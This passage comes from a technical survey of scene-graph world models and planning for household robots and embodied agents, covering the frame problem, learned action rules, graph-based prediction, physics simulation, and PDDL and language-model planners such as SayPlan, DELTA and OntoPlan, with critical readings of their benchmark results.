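While the cabinet is closed, one precondition of "take" is not met, so the software can rule that action out without trying it. Opening the cabinet changes its state from "closed" to "open". All the preconditions of "take" then hold, so the software predicts that taking the bottle will move it from the cabinet to the robot's hand.

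If the rules are right and every action succeeds, the fiftieth predicted state is as accurate as the first, whereas small errors add up in a model that predicts pixels. But the rules leave out the chance that an action fails. If each action works 95% of the time, all 50 succeed in only about 8% of attempts. The list of preconditions is also never complete. A programmer can require that the door is not locked, swollen with damp or blocked by a chair, but other things could still keep it from opening.

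### What an action leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. In ordinary logic, the rule that a cabinet is open after the robot opens it implies nothing about the toaster on the counter, so the software can't conclude that the toaster is still there or that it has moved. Someone has to add a statement that opening a cabinet doesn't move toasters. With 20 actions and 50 kinds of fact, of which each action changes two, this takes 960 extra statements.

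The formula above avoids the problem because $s'$ starts as a copy of $s$, so anything not in the two lists stays the same. The STRIPS planner, which the Stanford Research Institute developed for its robot Shakey around 1970, used this convention, and PDDL adopted it. The drawback is that the lists must contain every change, including indirect ones.

Suppose cup_2 stands on tray_1 in the kitchen, and the robot carries the tray to the dining room. The rule for moving a tray changes only the tray's location. If the graph also stores (cup_2, located_in, kitchen_1), the copied graph keeps that triple and places the cup both in the kitchen and on a tray in the dining room. The rule could list the cup too, but then it would also need to list the spoon in the cup and anything else the tray might hold.

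Storing only the direct links and deriving the rest is easier. Sakçak and Verdoja define inclusion as transitive, so anything inside a thing is also inside whatever contains that thing, and they keep only the links that don't follow from others. Moving the tray to another room replaces one link, and the new room of the cup and the spoon follows from it. OntoPlan's rule for carried objects works the same way.

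This solution covers only facts that follow from containment. If the cup was next to the kettle, that link is now false, but a rule about trays won't remove it. KnowRob avoids this by calculating such relations from positions, which works if the cup's recorded position is updated when the tray moves. Support is harder to handle. If bottle_3 was propping up a row of cookbooks, taking it makes the books fall, and no triple about the bottle implies this. Rotondi and colleagues give similar cases, such as a removed object that leaves its neighbours unstable, and list keeping a graph consistent through long chains of such changes as an open problem.

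### How much a graph can leave out

No graph contains everything about a kitchen, so some omissions must be harmless. Sakçak and Verdoja give an exact condition. Let $f(x, u)$ be the state that follows when the robot takes action $u$ in the complete state $x$, and let $\kappa$ reduce a complete state to a smaller graph. The smaller graph is sufficient for prediction if, for any two states $x$ and $s$ and any action $u$,

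$$\kappa(x) = \kappa(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(f(x,u)) = \kappa(f(s,u)).$$

Two situations that look the same in the graph must still look the same after any action. Suppose a graph records only whether a cabinet is open or closed. A locked cabinet and an unlocked one look the same when both are closed, but after the robot pulls the handle, one is open and the other isn't, so the graph fails this condition for the action "pull". The graph can leave out the cabinet's colour, because colour doesn't change the result of any action the robot can take.

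The smaller graph must also keep the distinctions the task depends on. If the software merges all the bottles in the cabinet into one node called "bottles", the graph can't show whether the robot delivered the steel one or a glass one. Sakçak and Verdoja prove that when both conditions hold, any plan that works in the smaller graph also works in the full one. The proof doesn't show that the full graph matches the real world. If the full graph lacks a node for the lock, both graphs predict the same wrong result.

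### Learning rules from interaction

Writing rules by hand takes time, and a robot's own experience contains most of the information they need. *GraSP-VLA* derives an action from the difference between two successive scene graphs. When a person moves a glass to a shelf, the effects are the links that disappear and appear around the glass. But a single difference also includes coincidences. If someone switched on the light at the same moment, the light coming on would look like an effect of moving the glass.

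*CausGround* learns an action's preconditions and effects by comparing many attempts. It varies the conditions and records the state before each attempt, the state after, and whether the attempt succeeded. Putting bread in the fridge fails when the fridge is closed and succeeds when it is open, so "open" becomes a precondition. The fridge's colour makes no difference, so it is left out. The software counts a change as an effect only if it reliably follows a successful attempt. It stores rules that hold for many objects as general rules and the rest with the particular object, because opening a fridge and opening a microwave have the same effect but may have different preconditions. It also links two actions when an effect of one satisfies a precondition of the other.

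In VirtualHome, a household simulator, this process produced 5,614 rules for 40 kinds of action. In RoboCasa, a simulator for kitchen robots, the researchers couldn't easily vary the conditions, so they used recorded trajectories. They counted a condition as a precondition if it was present every time the action succeeded. If the lights are on in every recording, this test makes "lights on" a precondition of opening a drawer. And if an action works whenever either hand is free, some recordings will show success without a free left hand and others without a free right hand, so the test rejects both conditions.

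To test how useful the rules were, the researchers gave them to Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that takes images and text. The model had to choose actions based on pictures of the VirtualHome scene. The next table shows how many of 75 household tasks it completed.

| Information given to the model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Images and task only | 8 (10.7%) |
| A structured description of the scene | 13 (17.3%) |
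| Scene description and preconditions | 27 (36.0%) |
| Scene description and effects | 29 (38.7%) |
| Scene description, preconditions and effects | 33 (44.0%) |

Each half of the rules alone more than doubled the number of completed tasks, and using both added only a few more. This makes sense because the effect "the fridge becomes open" is also a strong hint to open the fridge before putting bread in it. Across three sizes of Qwen model, the method raised average success from 24.9% to 53.3%. LookPlanGraph, adapted to the same task, averaged about 36%. In RoboCasa, the method raised success from 43.0% to 57.0% when the model chose one step at a time.

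VirtualHome is a favourable place to learn rules. Its actions are symbolic commands that a program accepts or rejects, so the method largely recovers rules that programmers wrote, whereas a real fridge door can stick or swing shut. VirtualHome's pictures also sometimes contradicted its record of the scene, and the researchers corrected those pictures with an image editor before the test. On a real two-armed robot, the method derived correct sequences of actions for two tasks (for example, opening a microwave, picking up the bread and placing it on a plate), but the researchers reported no success rates.

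None of these figures measures how often a predicted state was right. The closest evidence comes from SWITCH, a benchmark of questions about real interactions filmed from a person's viewpoint. It includes 225 questions about the state that results from an action. With the learned rules, average accuracy rose from 15.3% to 16.9% on those questions, and from 30.2% to 43.4% on questions about how to check a result. So the rules seem to help a model choose its next action more than they help it recognise the outcome.

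### Learning how a whole graph changes

A neural network can also learn the transition function directly. *Learning Knowledge Graph-based World Models of Textual Environments* (2021) did this for text adventure games such as *Zork1*, in which players read descriptions and type commands. Its network predicts only the difference between the current graph and the next, so the rest of the graph stays the same by default, as it does under the hand-written rules. *Modeling Worlds in Text* (2021) made this prediction task a benchmark. *Learning to Evolve Scenes* (2026) represents human activities in first-person video as edits to a scene graph. It predicts what will change but does not yet predict where.

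In *Embodied Graph*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a learned transition function in the 3D game Minecraft. Their system, the Relational World Model, first builds a graph from what the agent sees. A segmentation network outlines objects and areas in the image, and a depth network estimates how far away they are, which gives up to 256 candidate nodes. A filter scores each candidate by its relevance to the task, its rarity and how well it helps to cover the scene, and admits the highest-scoring ones. The filter learns relevance in hindsight, treating a candidate as relevant if the agent soon chose a target close to it. An admitted candidate updates a nearby stored node of the same type or becomes a new node. When the graph reaches its limit of 128 nodes, the software drops those that the agent hasn't seen for the longest time.

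Each node $j$ has its own latent state. One part, $h_j$, carries information forward in time, and the other, $z_j$, is random and represents what the model can't determine. Links connect every node to its four nearest neighbours, and a network computes a message along each link. The combined messages form the context $c_j$. The model then calculates

$$h_j^{t} = f\big(h_j^{t-1},\, z_j^{t-1},\, c_j^{t-1},\, A^{t-1}\big),$$

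where $A$ is the chosen action, such as moving to a particular block of ore. From the new states, further networks predict each node's position, type and size, the agent's inventory, and whether the action will create new nodes, as digging does when it exposes something. During training, the model learns to predict each new $z_j$ before it has the next image. It can then continue without images and predict a whole sequence of graphs.

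The agent trains on these predicted sequences. Every 50 steps in the game, it chooses a target node and whether to move to it or act on it. A separate network, a version of DreamerV3 with 200 million parameters, turns that choice into individual movements. The graph model has 4 million parameters.

Wu and colleagues trained each method for 5 million game steps and measured how often it obtained four materials. The agent started with the tools it needed.

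| Method | Stone | Iron | Gold | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 98.4% | 40.8% | 2.0% | 0% |
| LS-Imagine (predicts longer jumps in time) | 98.2% | 43.9% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Relational World Model | 98.8% | 48.7% | 3.5% | 6.94% |
| The same without messages | not reported | not reported | not reported | 2.48% |
| The same without the filter | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0% |

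The comparison with DreamerV3 isn't quite like for like. The Relational World Model receives its objects from a segmentation network that Wu and colleagues trained on hand-labelled game images, with diamond ore among the labels, while DreamerV3 had to learn what diamonds look like from rare rewards. DreamerV3's 0% reflects the short training budget, since it found diamonds in earlier work with far more training. The version without messages between nodes is a better comparison because it has the same segmentation network, filter and 200-million-parameter helper. Adding messages raised success from 2.48% to 6.94%, with standard deviations of 0.95 and 2.12 points over three training runs. The gain is probably real, although there were only three runs. In Crafter, a simpler 2D game, the full system scored 15.8% and DreamerV3 14.5%, a gap smaller than either method's standard deviation.

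The result is also weaker evidence about knowledge graphs than the word "relational" suggests, because the links have no labels such as "inside" or "made of" and mean only that two things are close together. Wu and colleagues leave learning better links to future work. The experiment therefore supports predicting objects separately and letting neighbours influence each other, but it doesn't test the use of stored facts.

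Wu and colleagues also argue that their model's predictions drift less than DreamerV3's over 500 game steps. Their model predicts object properties and DreamerV3 predicts images, so they couldn't compare the errors directly and instead divided each model's error by its own error at the first step. This ratio measures how much the error grows, not how large it is. A model whose error doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 would score better than one whose error grows fivefold from 0.01 to 0.05, even though the second model's final error is only a quarter as large.

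### Forecasts for web pages

The same system worked as a predictor for an agent that operates websites. The graph's nodes are the elements of a web page, such as buttons and text fields, and its links come from the page's structure. Wu and colleagues trained it on 94 recorded browser sessions and tested it on 35 other tasks in the management pages of an online shop. At each step, a small language model proposed three actions and a VLM chose one. The test conditions differed only in the forecast the VLM received for each action.

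| Forecast given to the VLM | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 35 (45.7%) |
| The next screen as an image | 18 of 35 (51.4%) |
| The elements that will change, from the graph model | 21 of 35 (60.0%) |

One task was to find a customer by phone number. The graph model predicted that typing into the search box would enter 8015551212, while clicking the "Filters" button would leave the box empty. The image model predicted almost the same blurred screen for both actions. A change that determines the next step can cover very few pixels, and a graph can represent it as one changed value. The same might be true for a robot that needs to know whether a lock has turned.

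The evidence is thin, because each condition ran only once. With graph forecasts, the system completed five more tasks than with no forecast and three more than with image forecasts. Even if the graph came out ahead on every task where two conditions differed, the paired test used for the road obstacles would give p = 0.06 and p = 0.25, respectively. In an earlier published test, the language model that proposed the actions had completed 19 of these 35 tasks (54.3%) on its own. Adding a VLM without forecasts lowered that score, so the net gain over the language model alone is two tasks. Web pages also list their elements exactly, unlike physical settings such as kitchens.

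### Using a predicted graph to correct predicted images

A robot can keep a visual model and predict a graph alongside it. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JointGV*, start with an existing model that predicts the next image in the form of features. A second network builds a small graph from the camera image, with one node for each part that matters to the task, and predicts how the graph will change under the same action. Since both predictions describe the same physical movement, the software can learn which changes in the graph correspond to which changes in the image features. It then adds a correction $C_t$ to the visual prediction:

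$$\widehat{Z}_{t+1} = \overline{Z}_{t+1} + C_t.$$

$\overline{Z}_{t+1}$ is the original prediction, and a fixed limit on the size of the correction $C_t$ keeps a bad graph from ruining a good image. In simulated walking and running, the correction reduced the error in joint positions by 11% to 28% over 32 steps. On recordings of a real robot arm with a swinging pole, it reduced one model's error in the pole's angle from 12.56 to 6.69 degrees. Lyu and colleagues also trained a controller in simulation to balance a pole, using only predicted sequences. The controller completed 46 of 50 attempts when trained on corrected predictions and none when trained on the original ones. The graph therefore improves prediction even though the output is still an image. However, it has a fixed set of nodes for each task, and training it requires labelled positions and relations.

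*Scanning While Imagining* (2026) uses graph prediction to guide a robot's ultrasound probe. Before the probe moves, the model predicts a graph of the anatomy that would appear after each candidate motion. Only the first predicted step depends on the candidate motion. The model fills in the later steps from what it has learned about reaching the goal, so it compares single moves rather than complete plans.

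### Friction, liquids and contact

Fung and colleagues note that high-level plans need only abstract changes, such as "the drawer is open", which make the search much smaller. But the outcome of many physical actions depends on quantities that a graph omits. Two bottles can have identical triples even if one is full and the other nearly empty. If the robot tilts both by 45 degrees, the full one pours and the other may not, so by Sakçak and Verdoja's condition the graph isn't sufficient for tilting. An engineer can add the fill level, but the result also depends on the width of the neck, the speed of the tilt and the thickness of the liquid.

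The rule that a cup moves with its tray similarly fails when the tray tilts too far. The cup starts to slide when the tangent of the tilt angle exceeds the friction coefficient. This happens at about 17 degrees with a coefficient of 0.3, and at about 11 degrees if the coefficient is 0.2, perhaps because the tray is wet. Soft objects are harder to predict, since no short list of triples describes the shape of a crumpled towel, let alone its shape after a robot pulls one corner.

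Adding more rules doesn't solve this. Beetz and colleagues point to earlier work that described egg cracking in logic, where the number of rules exploded even for simple manipulation. One reason is that the same movement has to be divided differently depending on the question. The force at the moment of impact may be enough to predict whether the shell breaks, but to predict whether pieces fall into the bowl, the software has to follow the hands after the impact.

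### Calling a physics simulator from the graph

KnowRob 2.0 leaves such predictions to a simulator, which keeps a copy of the robot's surroundings in a game engine, the software that calculates movement and images in video games. *KNOWROBSIM* (Haidu, Beßler and colleagues) explains how the engine works with the symbolic facts. Each object in the copy has a 3D model and a name that matches its entry in the knowledge base. To test an action, the robot's software runs it in the engine, for example by tilting a milk carton over a bowl at a chosen angle and height.

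Small monitoring programs translate the result back into symbols. When two objects begin or stop touching, a monitor records the event and its time. One object supports another if they touch and the upper one is stable. The engine represents milk as many small particles, so pouring starts when the first particle leaves the carton and ends when the last one does. If a particle touches the table during the pour, the software records a spill. The robot can then query the simulated attempts as it would query stored facts, to find which angles and heights filled the bowl and how much milk each one spilled.

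Beetz and colleagues point out that the frame problem doesn't arise here, because the engine recalculates the position of every object at each step. A cup moves with a tray because the tray pushes on it, and it slides off if the tray tilts too far. They also argue that general knowledge of gravity and collisions is less likely to have gaps than rules that people enter one by one.

The simulator also has limits. Beetz and colleagues say speed is a challenge and suggest simulating only a short time ahead, or running many variations overnight while the robot is idle. Haidu and colleagues warn that game engines handle many simultaneous contacts badly, which can make a simulated grasp numerically unstable. At the time, their system could simulate only the movement of an object and a simple robot hand. Physics engines have improved since, but firm grasps and soft materials are still hard to simulate.

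Neither paper measures how often a simulated spill matches a real one. Haidu and colleagues argue that such a test would evaluate the physics engine, not their system. But a robot deciding how to pour needs to know how reliable the prediction is, whichever component produced it.

The simulator also needs values for mass, friction and viscosity, and a graph often has no reliable ones. If the method of Nguyen and colleagues filled in the mass of bottle_3 as though it were 0.9 litres of solid steel, the simulated bottle would weigh about 7 kilograms instead of 0.3, and the simulated robot might fail to lift it. Haidu and colleagues reply to such objections that people predict pouring well enough without knowing a liquid's viscosity, and that a robot can identify the right model while it acts.

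Another approach, attributed to the psychologist Tomer Ullman and colleagues, is to simulate many versions of a scene with different plausible values for its unknown properties. If the robot doesn't know how full a bottle is, it could simulate 100 fill levels. If 30 end in a spill, it can tilt the bottle more slowly or weigh it first.

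## Planning with the graph and giving it to a language model

The rules for opening cabinet_1 and taking bottle_3 each predict one change. A plan is a chain of such predictions that ends in the state the user wants. To get a plan from a graph, software can either translate the graph into PDDL and run a symbolic planner, which searches for a chain of actions that reaches the goal, or write the graph out as text and ask a language model for the list of actions.

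A PDDL problem consists of a list of objects, the facts that hold at the start, and a goal such as (on bottle_3 table_1). The planner checks the preconditions of every action, so its plans are valid if the facts and the rules are right. But it can't use the request "get me something to drink from" until someone turns it into a formal goal. A language model can interpret the request directly, but without a precondition check, its plan may take the bottle out of a closed cabinet. Most recent systems combine the two and differ in which tasks they give the language model.

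### Why planners struggle with large graphs

If $b$ actions are possible at every step and the plan takes $d$ steps, there are $b^d$ possible sequences. Each additional cup, drawer or door can increase $b$ by adding actions. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026), a thesis on planning in large scene graphs, calls this a combinatorial explosion.

Agia, Jatavallabhula and colleagues (2022), in *TASKOGRAPHY*, tested existing planners on 3,734 PDDL problems made from the scene graphs of scanned buildings, which averaged two to three floors with seven rooms each. The robot has about five possible actions at each step in the simplest group of problems and about 60 in the hardest. Moving one object takes about 15 actions, which gives about 30 billion possible sequences with five choices at each step and about $5 \times 10^{26}$ with 60. Planners examine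 only a small part of this total, because many sequences lead to the same state and planners estimate which states are closer to the goal, but the total still grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

The table shows how often three of the planners failed or ran out of time. Fast Downward had ten minutes to find the shortest plan, while the other two had 30 seconds to find any plan. PLOI uses a neural network to rate each object's importance and plans with only the objects it rates as important.

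| Planner | Move 1 object | Move 2 objects | Move 10 objects | Move 5 objects named only by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward (shortest plan) | 4% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Fast Forward (any plan) | 0% | 0% | 9% | 47% |
| PLOI (any plan, important objects only) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The last column covers goals such as "put a cup on a table", where any cup and any table will do, so the planner has more possibilities to consider. The building seemed to matter less than the task. Fast Forward failed on 7% of the ten-object problems in one set of buildings and 9% in a set that Agia and colleagues describe as larger.

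Irrelevant objects still take up much of a planner's time. Agia and colleagues wrote a program called SCRUB that removes them before planning starts. If the goal is to put bottle_3 on table_1 in the dining room, SCRUB starts with the robot, the bottle and the table. It adds whatever contains them, such as cabinet_1, which holds the bottle, then whatever contains those, up to the rooms and floors. It keeps the routes between the rooms and deletes everything else.

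For goals that name particular objects, SCRUB removed more than two-thirds of the possible actions, and Agia and colleagues prove that a plan solves the smaller problem exactly when it solves the full one. For goals that name only types, SCRUB removed about a third, because it has to keep every cup if any cup will do. Even so, Fast Downward with SCRUB solved 51 of 70 problems in the last column in about two seconds each. Without SCRUB, it didn't find the shortest plans for these problems even in 24 hours.

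The proof assumes that the graph is complete and that the rules cover everything that matters. A program that follows only containment would delete a chair standing in front of the cabinet door, because the chair doesn't contain anything in the goal. The benchmark also leaves out the robot's physical movements and gives the planner every fact about the building.

### Searching room by room with SayPlan

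A language model has a similar problem with large graphs, because it has to read them. Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2023), in *SayPlan*, let the model choose which parts to read. Their graph has layers for floors, rooms, fixed items such as a fridge, and movable objects. For the instruction "Make Peter a coffee", the system works as follows:

1. Software collapses the graph so that only the floors are visible. This shortens the text by about 80%.
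2. The language model chooses a node to expand, such as the kitchen, and the software adds its contents to the text. If the model finds nothing useful there, it collapses the node again. The software lists the nodes already expanded so that the model doesn't go back to them.
3. When the model judges that it has found everything it needs, it drafts a plan, such as going to the office, picking up the mug and taking it to the kitchen. An ordinary shortest-path program works out the route between rooms.
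4. A simulator runs the draft on the graph. If an action is impossible, it returns a message such as "cannot pick up banana" when the fridge is closed. The model then revises the plan, and the cycle repeats until every action works.

The simulator in the last step is the kind of transition function described in the previous section. It checks whether each action is possible but not whether the plan does what the user asked, so a plan that brings Peter tea could pass.

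Rana and colleagues tested SayPlan on 90 instructions in an office floor with 37 rooms and a three-storey house with 28. They reported that the search shortened the text of the graph by up to 82.1% and that nearly all the revised plans were executable. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because language models have improved greatly and can process much longer texts. But many later systems still give the model only part of the graph and use a program to check its plans.

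### Letting a language model write the PDDL

*DELTA* (Liu, Palmieri and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to prepare the input for a symbolic planner, which does the search. The model writes the action rules from a plain-language description, then removes irrelevant items from the scene graph, writes the PDDL problem and splits the goal into sub-goals. The planner, Fast Downward, solves the sub-goals in order, starting each one from the state in which the previous one ended.

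Splitting the goal into sub-goals shortens each search. If three actions were possible at every step, a 40-step plan would have about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ sequences, while five separate eight-step plans would have $5 \times 3^8 = 32{,}805$ in total. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a robot had to collect six computer parts in a house with 11 rooms. Planning took 52 seconds with the whole goal and 0.013 seconds with sub-goals. The resulting plan can be slightly longer, such as 45 actions instead of the optimal 41 for cleaning one of the houses.

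Liu and colleagues compared DELTA with other methods on four tasks in each of three houses. They wrote their own version of SayPlan because its code was not available. All the methods in the table used GPT-4o.

| Method | Collect computer parts | Set the table | Clean the house | Set up a home office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 70% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| SayPlan without revision | 9% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
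| SayPlan | 69% | 71% | 54% | 40% |
| DELTA | 98% | 100% | 80% | 75% |

The last two tasks are harder because their steps depend on each other. The robot has to clean the mop before it mops the next room, and empty a shelf before moving it. Checking and revising accounted for almost all of SayPlan's success, since its first plans rarely worked.

The test ran each method 600 times, but these were 50 repetitions of 12 problems, so the percentages show little about other tasks. The houses had only 31 to 42 items each. DELTA's most common errors were false facts, such as a link between two rooms that aren't connected (37 trials), and missing attributes (25 trials).

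### OntoPlan's test on 150 tasks

OntoPlan avoids this source of error by taking the initial facts directly from the graph, which uses the same vocabulary as the PDDL rules. Nam and colleagues use the language model to interpret the instruction, look up the relevant objects with a search tool, and write the goal. A planning tool then builds a small PDDL problem from the objects named in the goal, their containers, and the routes through the building, and passes it to Fast Downward. If planning fails, the language model receives the planner's error message and revises the order or wording of the sub-goals.

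A goal can include conditions that apply before the final state. If a user asks the robot to wash a T-shirt from the bed and put it back, the T-shirt ends up where it started, so a planner that checked only its final location could satisfy the goal by doing nothing. The language model therefore has to specify that the T-shirt must at some point be in the washer while the washer is on. Other conditions must hold throughout, such as keeping the home office door closed while the robot opens all the other doors.

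Nam and colleagues tested the system in five buildings with 19 to 36 rooms. Each building had a small version with 50 to 121 objects, a medium version with 318 to 423, and a large version with 954 to 1,269. They wrote ten tasks for each version, 150 in total, and also tested DELTA and their own implementation of SayPlan on the same tasks. All three methods used GPT-4o and the same 16 actions. A program carried out each plan on the graph and checked the result. The last row shows the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

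| Average over 150 tasks | OntoPlan | SayPlan | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned a plan | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Every action could be executed | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Task success | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Tokens per task | 18,100 | 216,000 | 100,600 |

OntoPlan led SayPlan in task success by 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.69), so chance doesn't explain the lead. But its size depends partly on how the weaker methods failed. SayPlan returned no plan for 51 tasks, and in 44 of these its search ended when GPT-4o issued an invalid command, usually to expand or collapse an object instead of a room. DELTA returned no plan for 84 tasks, and in 61 of these GPT-4o had used objects in the PDDL problem without declaring them. Using a newer model or letting GPT-4o correct its commands would probably prevent many of these errors.

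All 149 plans that OntoPlan returned were executable, but the program that checked them used the same preconditions and effects as the planner. The result shows that the software is consistent with itself, but not whether a robot could carry out the plans.

The test also gave every method a complete and correct graph, because the facts came from annotations instead of sensors and Nam and colleagues added the extra objects in the larger versions. The result therefore applies to planning when the robot already knows everything about the building, which is much easier than planning with the graphs that robots build for themselves.

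### What the search tool and the planner each contributed

Nam and colleagues also ran OntoPlan with each of its two main parts removed in turn. Without the search tool, GPT-4o received the whole graph as text. Without the planner, it wrote the list of actions itself in a single attempt.

| Version | Success, small | Success, medium | Success, large | Average success | Tokens per task, small | Tokens per task, large |
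|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 17,100 | 19,700 |
| Whole graph as text | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 18,100 | 72,700 |
| No planner | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 23,600 | 26,900 |

Giving GPT-4o the whole graph instead of having it search hardly changed the success rate. Only the full system solved 13 of the tasks, and only the version without search solved another ten, a difference well within chance (p = 0.68). In the large buildings, however, the version without search used almost four times as many tokens. The similar success rates weaken the usual argument that language models need selective search because they can't find relevant information in a large graph, since even a model from 2024 did nearly as well without search on a graph of about 1,200 objects.

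Removing the planner cut the success rate to 0.31. The full system solved 87 tasks that the version without the planner failed, and failed only one that it solved. But this comparison doesn't isolate the planner's effect, because the version without it also lost the sub-goals and the chance to revise a failed plan. Liu and colleagues' test of SayPlan suggests that revision alone can greatly raise a language model's success rate. A fairer comparison would let the model correct its own plan after a program had checked it, and current models would probably need fewer corrections than GPT-4o did.

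### Query tools for language models

Robots can produce graphs far larger than the ones in OntoPlan's test. In *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs*, Ray, Arkin and colleagues drove a four-legged Spot robot through a summer camp about a kilometre across and built a graph with Hydra. The graph contains 314 objects, 124 regions such as parking areas, and 15,944 small places where the robot can walk. Written out in full, it takes about 17 million tokens.

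Ray and colleagues store the graph in a database and let the language model query it in Cypher, a standard language for searching graphs. If a user says "Bring me the bag from the lounge", the model writes a query for a bag inside a lounge, and the database returns the bag's identifier, O1. The model then writes a PDDL goal that places O1 where the user is, and a planner works out the route and the actions. The model can send another query if the first one fails or returns too little.

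The database can also do tasks that language models do unreliably. It can count objects, calculate which bag is closest to a truck, and find everything in a region by following the graph's links from objects to places and from places to regions.

The researchers compared this with giving the model, GPT-4.1, part of the graph as text, including every object, place and region. They tested both methods on the summer camp and one floor of a university building with 65 objects. Each site had 100 questions, such as "Which cars are in parking lots?", and instructions to translate into PDDL goals (102 for the building and 82 for the camp).

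| Method | Questions, building | Questions, camp | Instructions, building | Instructions, camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Graph as text | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The queries helped most with questions about the camp. For instructions in the small building, the two methods scored the same. For instructions in the camp, the queries raised the score from 0.41 to 0.56, a gain of about 12 of the 82 instructions. The text version read an average of 582,202 tokens for each instruction there, while the query version read about 4,000.

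This seems to contradict OntoPlan's result, where reading the whole graph did little harm. The difference is probably due to size. The text for OntoPlan's large buildings took up at most about 62,000 tokens at a time, roughly a ninth of the camp's. Ray and colleagues' questions also required counts and distances, where a database has a clear advantage.

The choice of model mattered as much as the method. With database queries, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, got 80% of the camp instructions and 88% of the building instructions right. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model that ran on one workstation, got 55% and 56%. A program marked an answer correct if its goal was logically equivalent to the right one, but didn't check whether the robot could reach that goal.

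### A short summary before each decision

A language model that starts with no information about the scene has to guess what to search for. Thea, the system in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives the model a short summary of the scene and lets it query for the details. Thea is a harness, the software that supplies a model's information, runs its tools and checks the results. Its design comes from coding agents, which read files, run tests and correct their own mistakes.

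Before each call to the model, Thea writes a new summary from its scene graph. The summary lists every object with a name such as cup_2, a rough position, a confidence score and the time of the last sighting. It also includes the robot's position, what the robot is holding, and the known contents of containers. The model also receives the current camera images. Each summary replaces the last, so the model doesn't have to work out from a long conversation which facts are still true.

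If the user asks for the red cup and the summary lists three cups, the model can request a stored picture of each one. It can also look up how the objects relate, for example to find the cup by the desk. When a search returns nothing, the model follows the open-world reading from the section on logical inference and looks again or checks a likely container before concluding that the object isn't there.

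Thea also limits which actions can change the graph. After the robot tries to pick up a cup, for example, a separate VLM compares the camera images with a description of the expected result. The software records that the robot is holding the cup only if the VLM confirms that the pickup succeeded.

Wang and colleagues compared Thea with five other systems on a two-armed robot, using 20 trials for each of two tabletop tasks and 15 for a task that also involved driving between tables. Thea had the highest success rate on all three. But they didn't test a version without the scene graph, and the other systems also lacked Thea's checks after each action, so we don't know how much the summary helped. The summary also grows by roughly 25 tokens per object, so one of OntoPlan's large buildings would add about 30,000 tokens to every decision. A robot there would probably need to summarise only the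 nearby rooms and search for the rest.

### Phrases tied to the wrong object

OntoPlan failed 17 of its 150 tasks, and in 13 of them GPT-4o matched a phrase in the instruction to the wrong object or place. For example, it took "the study" to mean a bedroom instead of the home office, and in another task chose the wrong one of two dining tables. A planner can't detect this kind of error because moving a lamp to the bedroom is as valid a plan as moving it to the home office. Of the other four failures, two came from incomplete goals, one from ignoring an instruction to avoid a corridor, and one from not producing a valid goal.

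The graph doesn't always show which object a phrase refers to. A user who asks for "the book I was reading yesterday" has to say which book that was. Nam and colleagues tested OntoPlan on ten such instructions. It reached the intended goal in one when an automatic reply told it to make reasonable assumptions, and in eight when a person answered its questions. The test was small, but it suggests that a robot should ask when several objects fit. The robot also has to recognise when it needs to ask. When a user told OntoPlan to "turn on the book" in the bedroom, it planned to switch on a lamp instead of asking.

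Better models make fewer of these errors, but they still make some. In Ray and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.1 got the goal wrong for about one in eight instructions in the small building and one in five at the camp. GPT-4.1 had trouble with phrases that depended on the graph's layers, such as an object in a certain region, whether it queried the graph as a database or read it as text. When it queried the database, it didn't always use the command for handling these phrases.

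A wrong label in the graph has the same effect. In a demonstration with the Spot robot, the graph listed a bag as a bicycle, so it contained no bag for the robot to fetch. The user noticed the error while asking about the scene, before sending the robot, and corrected it in ordinary language. The model turned the correction into a database update, and the robot then fetched the bag.

### Missing facts

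DELTA's language model has to copy the relevant facts into the PDDL problem, and it often leaves some out. If the problem doesn't include the fact that the corridor leads to the kitchen, the planner treats the kitchen as unreachable. In 18 of Nam and colleagues' tasks, DELTA found no plan because facts needed to reach the goal were missing. In 48 others, the problem referred to rooms, doors or stairs that the model hadn't declared.

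Reading facts straight from the graph prevents copying errors, but the graph itself may be missing facts, which PDDL planners usually treat as false. If the graph omits a door between two rooms, the planner reports that a possible task is impossible or sends the robot the long way round. The planner can also return a plan that won't work, for example when the graph omits the lock on a cabinet. LookPlanGraph, which confirms objects with the camera as it goes, can catch some of these errors before the robot acts on them.

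A rough calculation shows how much OntoPlan's result depends on its error-free graph. Suppose each task relies on five facts, such as the positions of two objects and the states of three doors, and each fact has a 90% chance of being correct in a graph built from sensor data. If errors are independent, all five facts are correct in about 59% of cases. If any wrong fact makes the task fail, OntoPlan's success rate would drop from 0.89 to about 0.53, even if nothing else got worse.

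### Plans that work in the graph and fail in the room

A plan can also fail when every fact in the graph is true. The graph may record that the robot is near the table, which satisfies the precondition for picking up the bottle, while the robot is a few centimetres too far away to reach it. Thea's checking model reported this cause for one failed grasp, and the robot moved closer before trying again. Wang and colleagues use the graph only to identify an object and get the robot near it, then use a new camera image to determine whether the robot can grasp the object from there.

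They also calculate how much checking and retrying can help. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, the checking model judges the outcome correctly with probability $\alpha$, and the robot has up to $k$ attempts. It tries again whenever the check reports a failure, which happens with probability $r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha$. The probability that a step ends in a real success is then

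$$p^* = p\,\alpha\,\frac{1 - r^k}{1 - r}.$$

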